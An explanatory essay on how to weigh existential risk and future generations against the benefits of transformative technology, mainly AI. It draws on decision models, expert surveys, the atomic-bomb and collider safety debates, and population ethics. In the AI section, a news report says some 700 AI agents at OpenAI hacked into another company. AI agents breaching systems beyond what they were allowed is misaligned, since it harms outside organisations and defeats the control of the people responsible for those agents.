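# How to weigh existential risk and future generations in decisions about transformative technology

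## What is being weighed when a technology could transform or end civilisation?

Existential risk is the risk of an event that kills all humans or permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. Transformative technology is technology that could change living standards or human prospects at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Philosophers and economists often study the two together because a single invention may bring both the transformation and the risk. Most recent work on how to weigh them concerns artificial intelligence (AI), but the reasoning starts from a choice that any sufficiently powerful invention could present.

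### A choice between two options

Suppose a society can use a technology that brings large gains with probability 1 − p and ends humanity with probability p. It can also do without. The usual way to compare the options is by expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the results. Let G stand for the value of the future if the technology works and S for the value of the future without it, and set the value of extinction at zero. Using the technology then has the higher expected value when

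(1 − p) × G > S, or equivalently p < 1 − S/G.

The rule accepts a risk of extinction of up to 20% if the good future is worth a quarter more than the ordinary one, and anything under 50% if it is worth twice as much. Few people would accept an almost 50% risk of extinction in exchange for a chance to double the value of the future, and much of the disagreement is about what G and S should include and whether any available option could double that value.

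Economists usually model this decision as if it were made by a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who chooses whatever gives society the most total welfare. This simplifies the calculation, but it obscures the fact that particular firms and governments make the real decisions.

Refusing the technology also carries risks. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, or some 62 million a year. He adds that other dangerous technologies will keep arriving whether or not anyone builds superintelligence, roughly AI that far exceeds human ability. Suppose humanity has a probability q of destroying itself without the technology, and that success with the technology would remove that danger. The condition becomes p < 1 − (1 − q) × S/G. If a good future is worth a quarter more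 than the ordinary one and q is 10%, the acceptable risk rises from 20% to 28%.

The daily deaths count against refusing the technology only to the extent that it would have prevented them, and Bostrom assumes it would prevent most. A reader who expects only modest medical progress from AI can accept his mortality figures and still think they are a weak reason against refusal.

### Whose lives count

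On the person-affecting view, outcomes matter only through their effects on particular people, which in these models means people alive now. On the impersonal view, the good lives future people would have are a reason to bring them into existence. The two views can lead to opposite rankings of the same options.

In Bostrom's simplest model, the average living person has 40 more years to live without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, assuming new medicine would hold everyone's yearly chance of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If p is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any p below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would fall to about 33%.

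Now suppose the planner can either launch today, with a 10% chance of extinction, or wait until everyone now alive has died and then launch with a 1% chance. Suppose also that if humanity survives the launch, future people will live a total of 100,000 years for each person alive today, equivalent to 1,250 lives of 80 years.

| Option | Expected years for each person alive now | Expected years for future people, per person alive now | Sum |
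|---|---|---|---|
| Launch today, 10% risk | 1,260 | 90,000 | 91,260 |
| Wait, 1% risk | 40 | 99,000 | 99,040 |

On the person-affecting view, only the years of people alive now count, and launching is better by 1,260 years to 40. On the impersonal view, future people's years are added to the total, and waiting is better. The future does not have to be astronomically large for this to happen. With these risks, waiting becomes better on the impersonal view once future people have more than about 13,600 years for each person alive now, or about 170 lives of 80 years. Whether possible lives should be added up in this way is a separate dispute.

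An economic model can capture the whole disagreement in one term. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) asks what share of national income a society should give up to make AI safer. He values the remaining lives of people already here, then adds a separate term for the welfare of future generations, which he sets to zero in his main calculation. Even at zero, most of his scenarios support spending at least 1% of income a year. So the person-affecting view does not by itself justify carelessness. It favours haste in Bostrom's model because living people stand to gain more than a thousand extra years of life in that model.

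### Size, permanence and consent

People who call a risk "existential" tend to have several objections in mind at once. The loss would be enormous, nobody could undo it, and it would fall on people who never agreed to the risk. A risk can have some of these features without the others, and each affects the decision differently.

The word "catastrophe" covers harms of very different sizes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, set the threshold for a catastrophic outcome at around a million deaths or $100 billion of losses. The experts thought that if AI developed along its current course, 18 of 24 kinds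 of risk each had a more than 10% chance of an outcome that bad within five years. Covid-19, which by Jones's count killed more than seven million people, would meet either threshold, yet it came nowhere near ending civilisation. High probabilities of harms this size are therefore little guide to the probability of extinction.

Damage is permanent if nobody can repair it later. A war might kill a large part of humanity but leave survivors who rebuild, whereas humans might lose control of AI systems without any deaths at first and never regain it. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Permanence matters most for timing, because a society that refuses a technology this year can accept it next year,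 but one that adopts it and goes extinct cannot reverse the decision. Delay thus has an option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. It also does permanent harm, because people die in the meantime whom the technology could have saved.

Consent is a separate problem that better odds do not solve. Bostrom rejects the common comparison of AI development with Russian roulette and instead compares it to a risky operation for a patient with severe heart disease. On his assumptions, this represents the survival odds fairly. But a patient decides about his own life, while a handful of companies and governments would decide for some eight billion people, and nobody can ask those not yet born. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute, Jones worries that entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more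 risk than the average person and so take gambles that most people would refuse. There is a similar mismatch in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, where experts rated AI users and the general public as the most vulnerable but assigned most of the responsibility to developers and governing bodies.

A gamble with good expected value can still wrong the people who bear its risks without being asked. This objection also has some force against a ban, which takes the decision away from a dying person who would gladly accept the odds.

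### Why the question is now mostly about AI

With AI, the large gain and the large danger come from the same ability. Jones imagines a hundred million first-rate virtual scientists working towards nearly free clean energy and cures for cancer. Such experts could also help someone design a virus ten times deadlier and more virulent than smallpox. Besides misuse, Jones raises a problem from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which is how people could keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves. In the SIEPR article, Jones says of fantastic growth and serious danger, "Maybe those two things go together." If he is right, nobody can estimate G and p independently, and someone who is optimistic about what AI can do has a reason to raise both.

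In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were racing to build systems they could not fully control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions, then put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. The newspaper linked these fears to the spread of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Some 700 of them at OpenAI had hacked into another company that summer. The Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that Hubinger was giving his own view, not Anthropic's. He considers the risk from today's models low.

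Other insiders have given higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI at a reported 70%. Averaging these with Hubinger's number would be a mistake, because Irving named no period in the cited interview, while Williams was speaking of the next three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

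### What AI researchers estimate

Surveys at least collect many people's answers to the same question. The longest-running series comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which began polling researchers at leading AI venues in 2016. It published its newest results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, although the answers date from December 2024.

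The main question is how likely future advances in AI are to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the new round, the median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey. When AI Impacts pooled the answers to three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

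| Round | Respondents in the whole survey | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Long-run effect of human-level AI "extremely bad", with extinction as the example | 5% | – |
| 2023 | 2,778 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2024, published 2026 | 1,580 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% | 18.3% |

The 2016 figure, from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), comes from a different question, which assumed that human-level AI would arrive and counted any extremely bad result. The 2023 round, described by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, is the better comparison. Jones notes that the median that year was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. The median on the main question has since doubled, but the mean has moved by only about two points. The doubling probably overstates the change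 in opinion, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a fairly small shift can move the median from 5% to 10%.

The survey has clear limits. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. It then removed those it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. The sample probably underrepresents staff of the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at such venues. The answers were also more than 18 months old when published, which is a long time in this field.

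The wording of the questions also strongly affects the answers. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but when AI Impacts asked about the automation of every occupation, the date moved to 2098. A 56-year gap between such similar ideas should lower trust in the precision of the extinction figure. That figure also combines extinction with disempowerment, so it is not a probability of extinction alone. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the 2023 question and reported the complaint that such scenarios distract from discrimination, privacy and labour rights.

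AI researchers tend to raise other worries when asked open questions. Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, which describes the hand-coding of thousands of written replies, likewise reports concerns that are more varied and more immediate than extinction. These findings are compatible with the 10% figure, since someone can give a disaster a one-in-ten chance and still worry more about disinformation day to day. But they show that the high estimates come from people answering a questionnaire that had just asked them to think about extinction.

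The spread of answers may matter more than the typical answer. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of answers from the 1,321 researchers who responded to the main question in 2023 ranged from 0% to 70%. He also notes that estimates from specialists and from forecasters with strong general records differ about tenfold. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, but he thinks the models largely echo what people have published, so their agreement adds little evidence. The surveys show that many researchers take the risk seriously, but they leave p so uncertain that the rule for the two-option choice could favour either option.

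### The quantities that decide the answer

People who agree on the probability of catastrophe could still disagree about whether to accept it, because other quantities change the acceptable risk just as much. One is the discount rate, which sets how much less a benefit counts for each year it is delayed. Bostrom's example compares remaining life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years, each with a constant yearly chance of death. Discounting future years of life at 3% lowers the acceptable risk in that example from 97% to about 44%.

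The answer also depends on the curvature of utility, or how fast extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. If a fiftyfold rise in income adds little to the value of an already comfortable life, G is barely larger than S and almost no risk of extinction is acceptable. The choice of whose lives to count can reverse the ranking.

The last quantity is how much we can learn by waiting. Suppose ten years of safety research would cut the risk that humanity doesn't survive the launch from 10% to 5%. That would make the launch safer, but at the death rate in Bostrom's model, about 22% of the people now alive would die before it happened. If we learned nothing in those ten years, these people would have lost their chance to benefit from the technology for no gain in safety.

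## How did earlier projects judge a small chance of destroying the world?

At least twice, physicists have had to decide whether to go ahead with a project that someone feared could end the world. During the Second World War, scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, asked whether a nuclear explosion could set fire to the air. Half a century later, particle physicists had to answer fears that a new collider would destroy the Earth. Both groups concluded that they could safely proceed. The world's survival alone doesn't show that they judged the risk well, because a project with a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster would also turn out fine almost every time.

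### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy if they collide hard enough to react. The fear was that a bomb might heat the surrounding air enough to start these reactions, which would heat the next layer of air, and so on around the planet. The physicists Konopinski, Marvin and Teller argued against this in a Los Alamos report. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* dates the report to 1946, a year after the first bomb test, so it cannot have been used to approve the test, although it summarised calculations from the bomb project.

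The three physicists compared the energy that nitrogen reactions would produce in hot air with the energy that hot electrons would lose as radiation. The fire could spread only if the gains exceeded the losses. Where they were unsure of the physics, they chose the assumption that made ignition more likely. For example, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so they used a high estimate based on the size of the nuclei. The losses were still larger at every temperature. The margin narrowed at extreme temperatures, which only bombs far larger than any then planned could have produced.

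They did not estimate the probability of disaster. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent points out that they also conceded a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way. They wanted more research because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

The famous number comes from an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the project's scientific leaders, that the novelist Pearl Buck published in *American Weekly* in 1959. According to Kent's account of the interview, Compton had decided to stop the tests if the chance of global catastrophe proved greater than three in a million, and the calculations put the chance slightly lower. The science journalist John Horgan, in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, gives one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

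Kent doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, a leading physicist at Los Alamos, about it through an intermediary. Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and called it "far, far too large". Bethe also told Horgan that he had been completely certain the air would not ignite. Before the test, he worried only that the bomb's initiator, which he had helped design, might not work.

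Kent nevertheless thinks Compton probably said it and meant it, since Compton never corrected Buck. Kent knows of no controversy after the article appeared. But Compton's silence is weak evidence, and a remark made 14 years after the test may not describe a rule that anyone followed at the time. It's safer to treat three in a million as a risk that a senior scientist was apparently willing to defend in public.

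### Why physicists thought the colliders were safe

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. The most serious fear concerned strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing a type of quark that ordinary matter lacks. A negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb atomic nuclei, and might keep growing until it consumed the planet.

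Brookhaven's director commissioned a review from four physicists. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues' *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* argues mainly from theory. Strange matter could cause a disaster only if it were stable in bulk, if small lumps of it (strangelets) lasted long enough to do harm and carried negative charge, and if the collider could make them. The reviewers considered each condition unlikely. Under one model, the chance of making a typical dangerous strangelet during RHIC's ten-year life was about 2 × 10⁻³⁵, and they regarded even that as generous.

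They also had evidence from nature. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have struck the Moon for billions of years, causing about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei without destroying it. The evidence was stronger against another feared disaster, in which a collision would tip empty space into a different state and destroy everything. Cosmic rays had already caused about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us, while RHIC was planned to produce 2 × 10¹¹.

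Lunar evidence has a weakness in the strangelet case. A cosmic ray hits a nucleus at rest, so a strangelet made on the Moon would probably fly off fast and break up. RHIC's two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet made there might be slow enough to survive. The limit on the risk therefore depends on how strangelets form and which lunar collisions are comparable to RHIC's. Jaffe and colleagues calculated an upper bound of one in 50 billion over ten years when they counted iron collisions at lower energies. With stricter comparisons, the bound rose to as much as one in 100,000. If only gold collisions at RHIC's full energy counted, the Moon's survival set no useful limit.

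Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, tried to close this gap by considering cosmic rays that hit each other in space. Some of those collisions would leave slow strangelets, which would drift into the gas that forms stars and later blow the stars up. Astronomers see only a few exploding stars per galaxy in a thousand years, which limits how many strangelets such collisions can be making. From this limit, they calculated an upper bound of one in 50 million on the chance of disaster over RHIC's ten years. But Jaffe and colleagues found a gap in this argument too, because a strangelet that lasted just long enough to start growing on Earth could decay in space long before a star formed.

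### How small is small enough?

None of these papers compared its bound with an agreed limit on acceptable risk. According to Kent, the first version of the Brookhaven review nevertheless described bounds as weak as one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues wrote that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. Their bound allows a risk of one in 500 million per year, so it is consistent with a high probability of destroying the Earth over that period.

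Kent proposed that when an upper bound on the risk is the only reassurance available, people should ask whether they would proceed if the true risk were exactly that high. He multiplied each bound by the six billion people then alive to get the expected deaths. To roughly estimate the number of future people, he assumed a population of ten billion for another billion years, with each person living 100 years, which gives 10¹⁷ lives.

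| Evidence behind the bound | Bound on the risk over ten years | Expected deaths among people alive | Expected loss of future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, iron at lower energies | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 | 2 million |
| Exploding stars | 1 in 50 million | 120 | 2 billion |
| Moon, gold at lower energies | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 | 200 billion |
| Moon, iron at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 | 1 trillion |

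Kent argued that no government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 members of the public. If society is averse to risk, a one-in-50-million chance of killing everyone, which also means 120 expected deaths, is at least as bad. By the same arithmetic, a three-in-a-million chance would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths among the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945. A government at war might accept that, but it is hard to imagine one accepting it for a physics experiment.

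Kent also compared the bounds with British rules for nuclear waste, which he read as forbidding more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing about five people. Killing everyone alive would be about a billion times worse, so a consistent limit would be 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Counting future lives lowers the limit to 10⁻²². The exploding-star bound is two million times too weak to meet even the first limit. Kent admitted that the second limit is controversial, since it treats the absence of future people as a loss.

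Álvaro de Rújula, who led CERN's panel and co-wrote the exploding-star paper, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. But this is the standard way to calculate expected deaths, and calling it absurd doesn't explain what should replace it. Jaffe and colleagues had a better reply. In their revised version, they dropped the reassuring descriptions, declined to say what risk was acceptable, and said that they relied on theory and had never needed the cosmic-ray bounds. They also warned that "worst case" reasoning has no end, because someone can always invent stranger physics to get round the evidence.

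Kent accepts part of this. The figure of 120 deaths was an upper limit, not a forecast, and he says that the true risk is zero if current theory is right. RHIC was probably safe, as the physicists said, but Kent was right that the published bounds could not establish this. He believes that the government approved the experiments partly because of the original review, and in April 2003 he found that Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version.

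Some people involved in the policy suggested an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, about one in a billion a year. Dar and colleagues' bound is slightly too high to pass even this test. Kent rejects the test because an unavoidable danger doesn't justify imposing an avoidable one on other people. He has more sympathy for the objection that his calculations leave out the benefits of the research. He replies that benefits might justify a risk but cannot make it negligible, which is what the public had heard it was.

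### When the argument may be wrong

The debate revived before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) opened at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. This time most of the fear was about microscopic black holes. Physicists published no probability of disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference.

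Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take such a number at face value. A calculation gives the chance of catastrophe if the reasoning behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. The probability we need is then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

Here P(X|A) means the probability of X given A. Suppose a safety report puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The first term is about one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and 99.9% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the report's figure were 10⁻⁴⁰, the total would still be about one in a million.

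One in a thousand is a plausible guess for the chance that an argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received the scrutiny given to those in the top journals. They also count about 30 steps in the exploding-star argument. If each step has a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%.

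Good experts also make mistakes, even when the stakes are high. In 1954 the Castle Bravo bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight, because its designers at Los Alamos had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that its safety case relied too heavily on the Earth's survival as evidence, since nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. After correcting for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

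The hardest number to estimate is P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive and a one-in-10,000 chance that the argument is flawed, P(X|not A) would have to be below 0.15% to stay within that limit. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument.

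Jaffe and colleagues had already given part of an answer when they pointed out that the assumptions which defeat the cosmic-ray bounds do not make dangerous strangelets any more likely. A mistake in a safety proof doesn't create a hazard, and the Tegmark and Bostrom correction did not overturn the conclusion. If P(X|not A) were one in a trillion in the earlier example, a flawed argument would add almost nothing to the report's one in a billion. Deciding between one in a thousand and one in a trillion takes a judgement about physics, which the formula doesn't supply and the safety report was meant to make unnecessary.

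Separate safety arguments can help, because a disaster then requires all of them to fail. *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) gives three. The first is that quantum theory implies that tiny black holes decay almost instantly. The second is that if they didn't decay, they would probably keep an electric charge. In that case, the Earth would already have captured charged black holes made by cosmic rays, without harm. The third argument assumes that the first two are wrong.

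In the theories that allow such black holes, gravity is unusually strong over very short distances, and the danger depends on how far this extra strength reaches. If it reaches less than 200 ångströms (20 billionths of a metre), a black hole inside the Earth would grow too slowly to matter during the Sun's lifetime. If it reaches more than about 15 ångströms, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars that have in fact lasted a billion years or more. Together, these ranges cover every possible distance, so no dangerous case remains.

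Ord and colleagues praise this structure but still wanted further analysis before the LHC started. The people checking the argument were less independent than its layers were. Mangano also belonged to the five-person group that wrote CERN's official assessment, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues' *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008). Ord and colleagues recommend a separate "red team" to look for faults, and Kent wants experts with no stake in the experiment.

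### Why AI is a different kind of case

The Los Alamos physicists could compare energy gained with energy lost because they understood the main processes involved. Nobody has a comparably settled theory of when a highly capable AI system would escape human control. There is also no evidence about AI comparable to the Moon's survival through billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions, which physicists used to judge the risk from particle colliders.

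Collider physicists argued over bounds like one in 50 million, whereas the median AI researcher gives a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. At that level, correcting for flawed arguments matters much less. Ord and colleagues note that the correction might move an estimate from 10% to 10.001%, and errors in the reasoning could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI with the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, argues that the fear of tiny probabilities prohibiting everything hardly applies to AI, because the claimed risks are "very far from tiny". Those claims rest on contested expert judgement, but decision-makers have to use such judgements when doing nothing is also a choice.

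In 2025 Tegmark proposed that AI developers calculate and publish the chance of losing control of a highly advanced system, as their own version of Compton's figure.

Kent's multiplication also works for AI. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. No developer can call a risk that large negligible, so any case for accepting it has to rest on the benefits.

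## Why might extinction be worse than the deaths it involves?

At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Peace is clearly the best and extinction the worst. Parfit asked whether the gap is larger between peace and the 99% war or between the 99% war and extinction.

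With eight billion people alive, a war that killed 99% of them would cause 7.92 billion deaths, and extinction would add another 80 million. If only deaths matter, the difference between peace and the 99% war is much larger than the difference between that war and extinction. Parfit expected most people to reason this way, but he thought the second difference was larger, because the survivors of the war could rebuild and their descendants might live on for millions of years. If he is right, a 1% risk of extinction is far worse than a 1% risk of the 99% war, even though the expected deaths are almost the same.

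### How people answer Parfit's question

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of Parfit's question to members of the public in Britain and the United States and to students at Oxford. They replaced his war with an unnamed catastrophe and lowered the death toll from 99% to 80%, to make recovery more believable. Participants first ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and extinction. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said which difference was greater, the one between the first two outcomes or the one between the last two. Only 23% of the British participants in this group agreed with Parfit that the second difference was greater. His own wording might have won even less support, because the last two outcomes would then differ by only 1% of people rather than 20%.

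Other participants saw altered versions. In one, the catastrophe struck zebras, and in another it made people sterile without killing them. A third version added a reminder that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and have a long future. In the "utopia" version, humanity would enjoy a very long future without war, crime or sadness if it survived. Schubert and colleagues also tested 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause. The table shows the share who thought the step to extinction was the larger one.

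| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the victims and neglect the long-term consequences. The reminder results support this, although a reminder can also hint at the answer the researchers want. The utopia version changes the facts of the scenario as well as what people focus on, so it mainly shows that many people care about a long future if it is a very good one.

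A newer study suggests that people don't set priorities by multiplying probabilities and stakes. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that about 70% of participants in both the United States and China thought extinction within a century would be bad. But when Americans ranked eight social issues, they put preventing extinction behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American gave a 5% chance of extinction this century and said the chance would have to reach 30% for preventing it to become the top priority.

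In one experiment, some participants first considered a risk to everyone in a city of a million people. This lowered the median probability at which they would make extinction the top priority from 20% to 9.5%, but had no clear effect on how they ranked extinction against other issues. Opinion surveys can't establish whether Parfit was right, but they suggest that a government acting on his answer would give preventing extinction a much higher priority than its voters do.

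### How much future is there to lose?

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many potential lives are lost for each second that humanity delays settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. The supercluster contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If the resources around each star could support ten billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once, and more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost with each second of delay. If computers powered by those stars could run minds like ours, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives a second.

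Bostrom concluded from these figures that we should develop technology as safely as possible, rather than as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, and a delay of ten million years is only 1% of a billion years. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of more than ten million years. By the same reasoning, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than one in a hundred million.

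The comparison between delay and extinction doesn't depend on the number of lives per second, because both waste the same kind of future. A reader who finds computer minds absurd can therefore still accept the argument. It does require the impersonal view, a future that could last extremely long, and the assumption that welfare counts about equally whenever it occurs, which heavy discounting would deny. Bostrom wrote that on the person-affecting view, extinction would cut about 40 years from each life, making it a large disaster on a scale similar to poverty and disease. That assessment changes if people alive today might live long enough to enjoy the distant future, a possibility his 2026 paper explores.

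Bostrom was writing mainly for utilitarians, who want to maximise total welfare. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend a broader claim, that the most important feature of our actions is their effect on the far future. Thornley explains in *Summary* that one version of this claim is about the value of actions and another is about what we should do. People can accept that helping the far future would do the most good but deny that they must do it, perhaps because they have stronger duties to people alive now.

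Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, begin by observing that an enormous number of people could exist in the future, even on conservative estimates. They add that all the consequences of an action matter, whenever they happen. Adrian Kent, in his criticism of the collider safety reports, gives a rough figure of 10¹⁷ future lives. If preventing extinction now would secure all those lives, cutting the risk by even one in a trillion would save 100,000 of them in expectation.

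The obvious objection is that nobody can predict what an action will do over thousands of years, since most effects fade or become impossible to trace. Greaves and MacAskill therefore look for "persistent states", conditions that tend to last once the world enters them. Extinction is the clearest example, since an extinct species doesn't come back. This answers the objection well for actions that clearly reduce the risk of extinction, but it is often hard to know which actions do. Research meant to make a dangerous technology safer, for instance, might also make it arrive sooner.

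Even supporters disagree about how far the argument goes. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, think the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism and leave open whether a more expansive form is true. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, want governments to do much more to prevent catastrophes, but object that the longtermist argument could justify imposing extreme sacrifices on the present generation for tiny reductions in risk.

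### Is it good to create happy people?

Many people reject the premise that a happy life which never begins is a loss. In the best-known version of this view, the philosopher Jan Narveson says that we want to make existing people happy but have no preference for creating more happy people. Torres (2025) reports in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* that Narveson concluded we have no moral obligation to keep humanity going. When Schubert and colleagues asked Americans whether a new happy person makes the world better, the average answer was 4.45 on a seven-point scale, close to the midpoint.

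Neutrality about new lives is hard to state consistently, as the philosopher John Broome has argued. Suppose Anna exists whatever we do, Ben may or may not be born, and a wellbeing score above zero means a life worth living.

| Future | Anna's welfare | Ben's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Never exists |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 5 |

If adding a happy person is neutral, B is no worse than A. C is better than B, because Ben gains much more than Anna loses. So C cannot be worse than A, because B, which is worse than C, would then be worse than A too. But moving from A to C harms Anna, so adding Ben's life, which was supposed to be neutral, must have made up for that harm.

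Models that count only people alive now avoid this result by ignoring Ben, so they would rank B above C even if he were certain to be born. Under a less extreme version of neutrality, A and C can be incomparable, but then it is also hard to say how bad extinction would be.

Most people think a couple would have a strong reason not to conceive a child they knew would live in constant agony, but no similar duty to conceive a child who would be happy. Philosophers call this the asymmetry. In its simplest form, it makes every large future look bad. If another 100 billion people are born and 1% of them have lives not worth living, those billion miserable lives count against continuing, and the happy lives do nothing to offset them.

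The philosopher David Benatar accepts a similar conclusion. He holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is not bad unless somebody is deprived of it. He favours extinction through people choosing not to have children, and he opposes killing.

The philosopher Johann Frick explains the asymmetry by comparing it to promises. You have a reason to keep a promise you've made, but no reason to make promises just so that you can keep them. Similarly, if we create people, we should make sure their lives go well, but this gives us no reason to create them. This explains well why parents have no duty to have happy children. But it doesn't fully answer the worry about the miserable 1%, because keeping your promises to most people doesn't make up for breaking one.

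A separate difficulty, the non-identity problem, arises because our choices can affect who will exist. In Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, a lazy technician fails to check a tank of nuclear waste, and two centuries later a leak kills and injures thousands of people. The same people would have been born if he had done his job, so he has harmed them. But if a government adopts a risky energy policy that changes where people live, whom they meet and when they have children, everyone alive two centuries later might owe their existence to that policy. If it then causes a leak, the victims cannot say that a safer policy would have been better for them, since they would never have been born under it.

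Few people think the government's choice is harmless, so the case counts heavily against the idea that an outcome can be bad only if it is worse for some particular person. But it doesn't show that an empty future is bad, because people exist under both energy policies. We can prefer the future in which people live better lives without wanting more people to exist.

### Reasons that don't depend on adding up lives

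Some philosophers think extinction would be a special loss even if possible people's happiness counts for nothing. In a passage that Torres quotes, Samuel Scheffler argues that part of valuing something is wanting it to last. Someone who values music or friendship has a reason to want people to keep making music and forming friendships. Scheffler also thinks many of us would lose motivation if we knew humanity was about to end. For example, a scientist might see little point in looking for a cure that no one would be alive to use.

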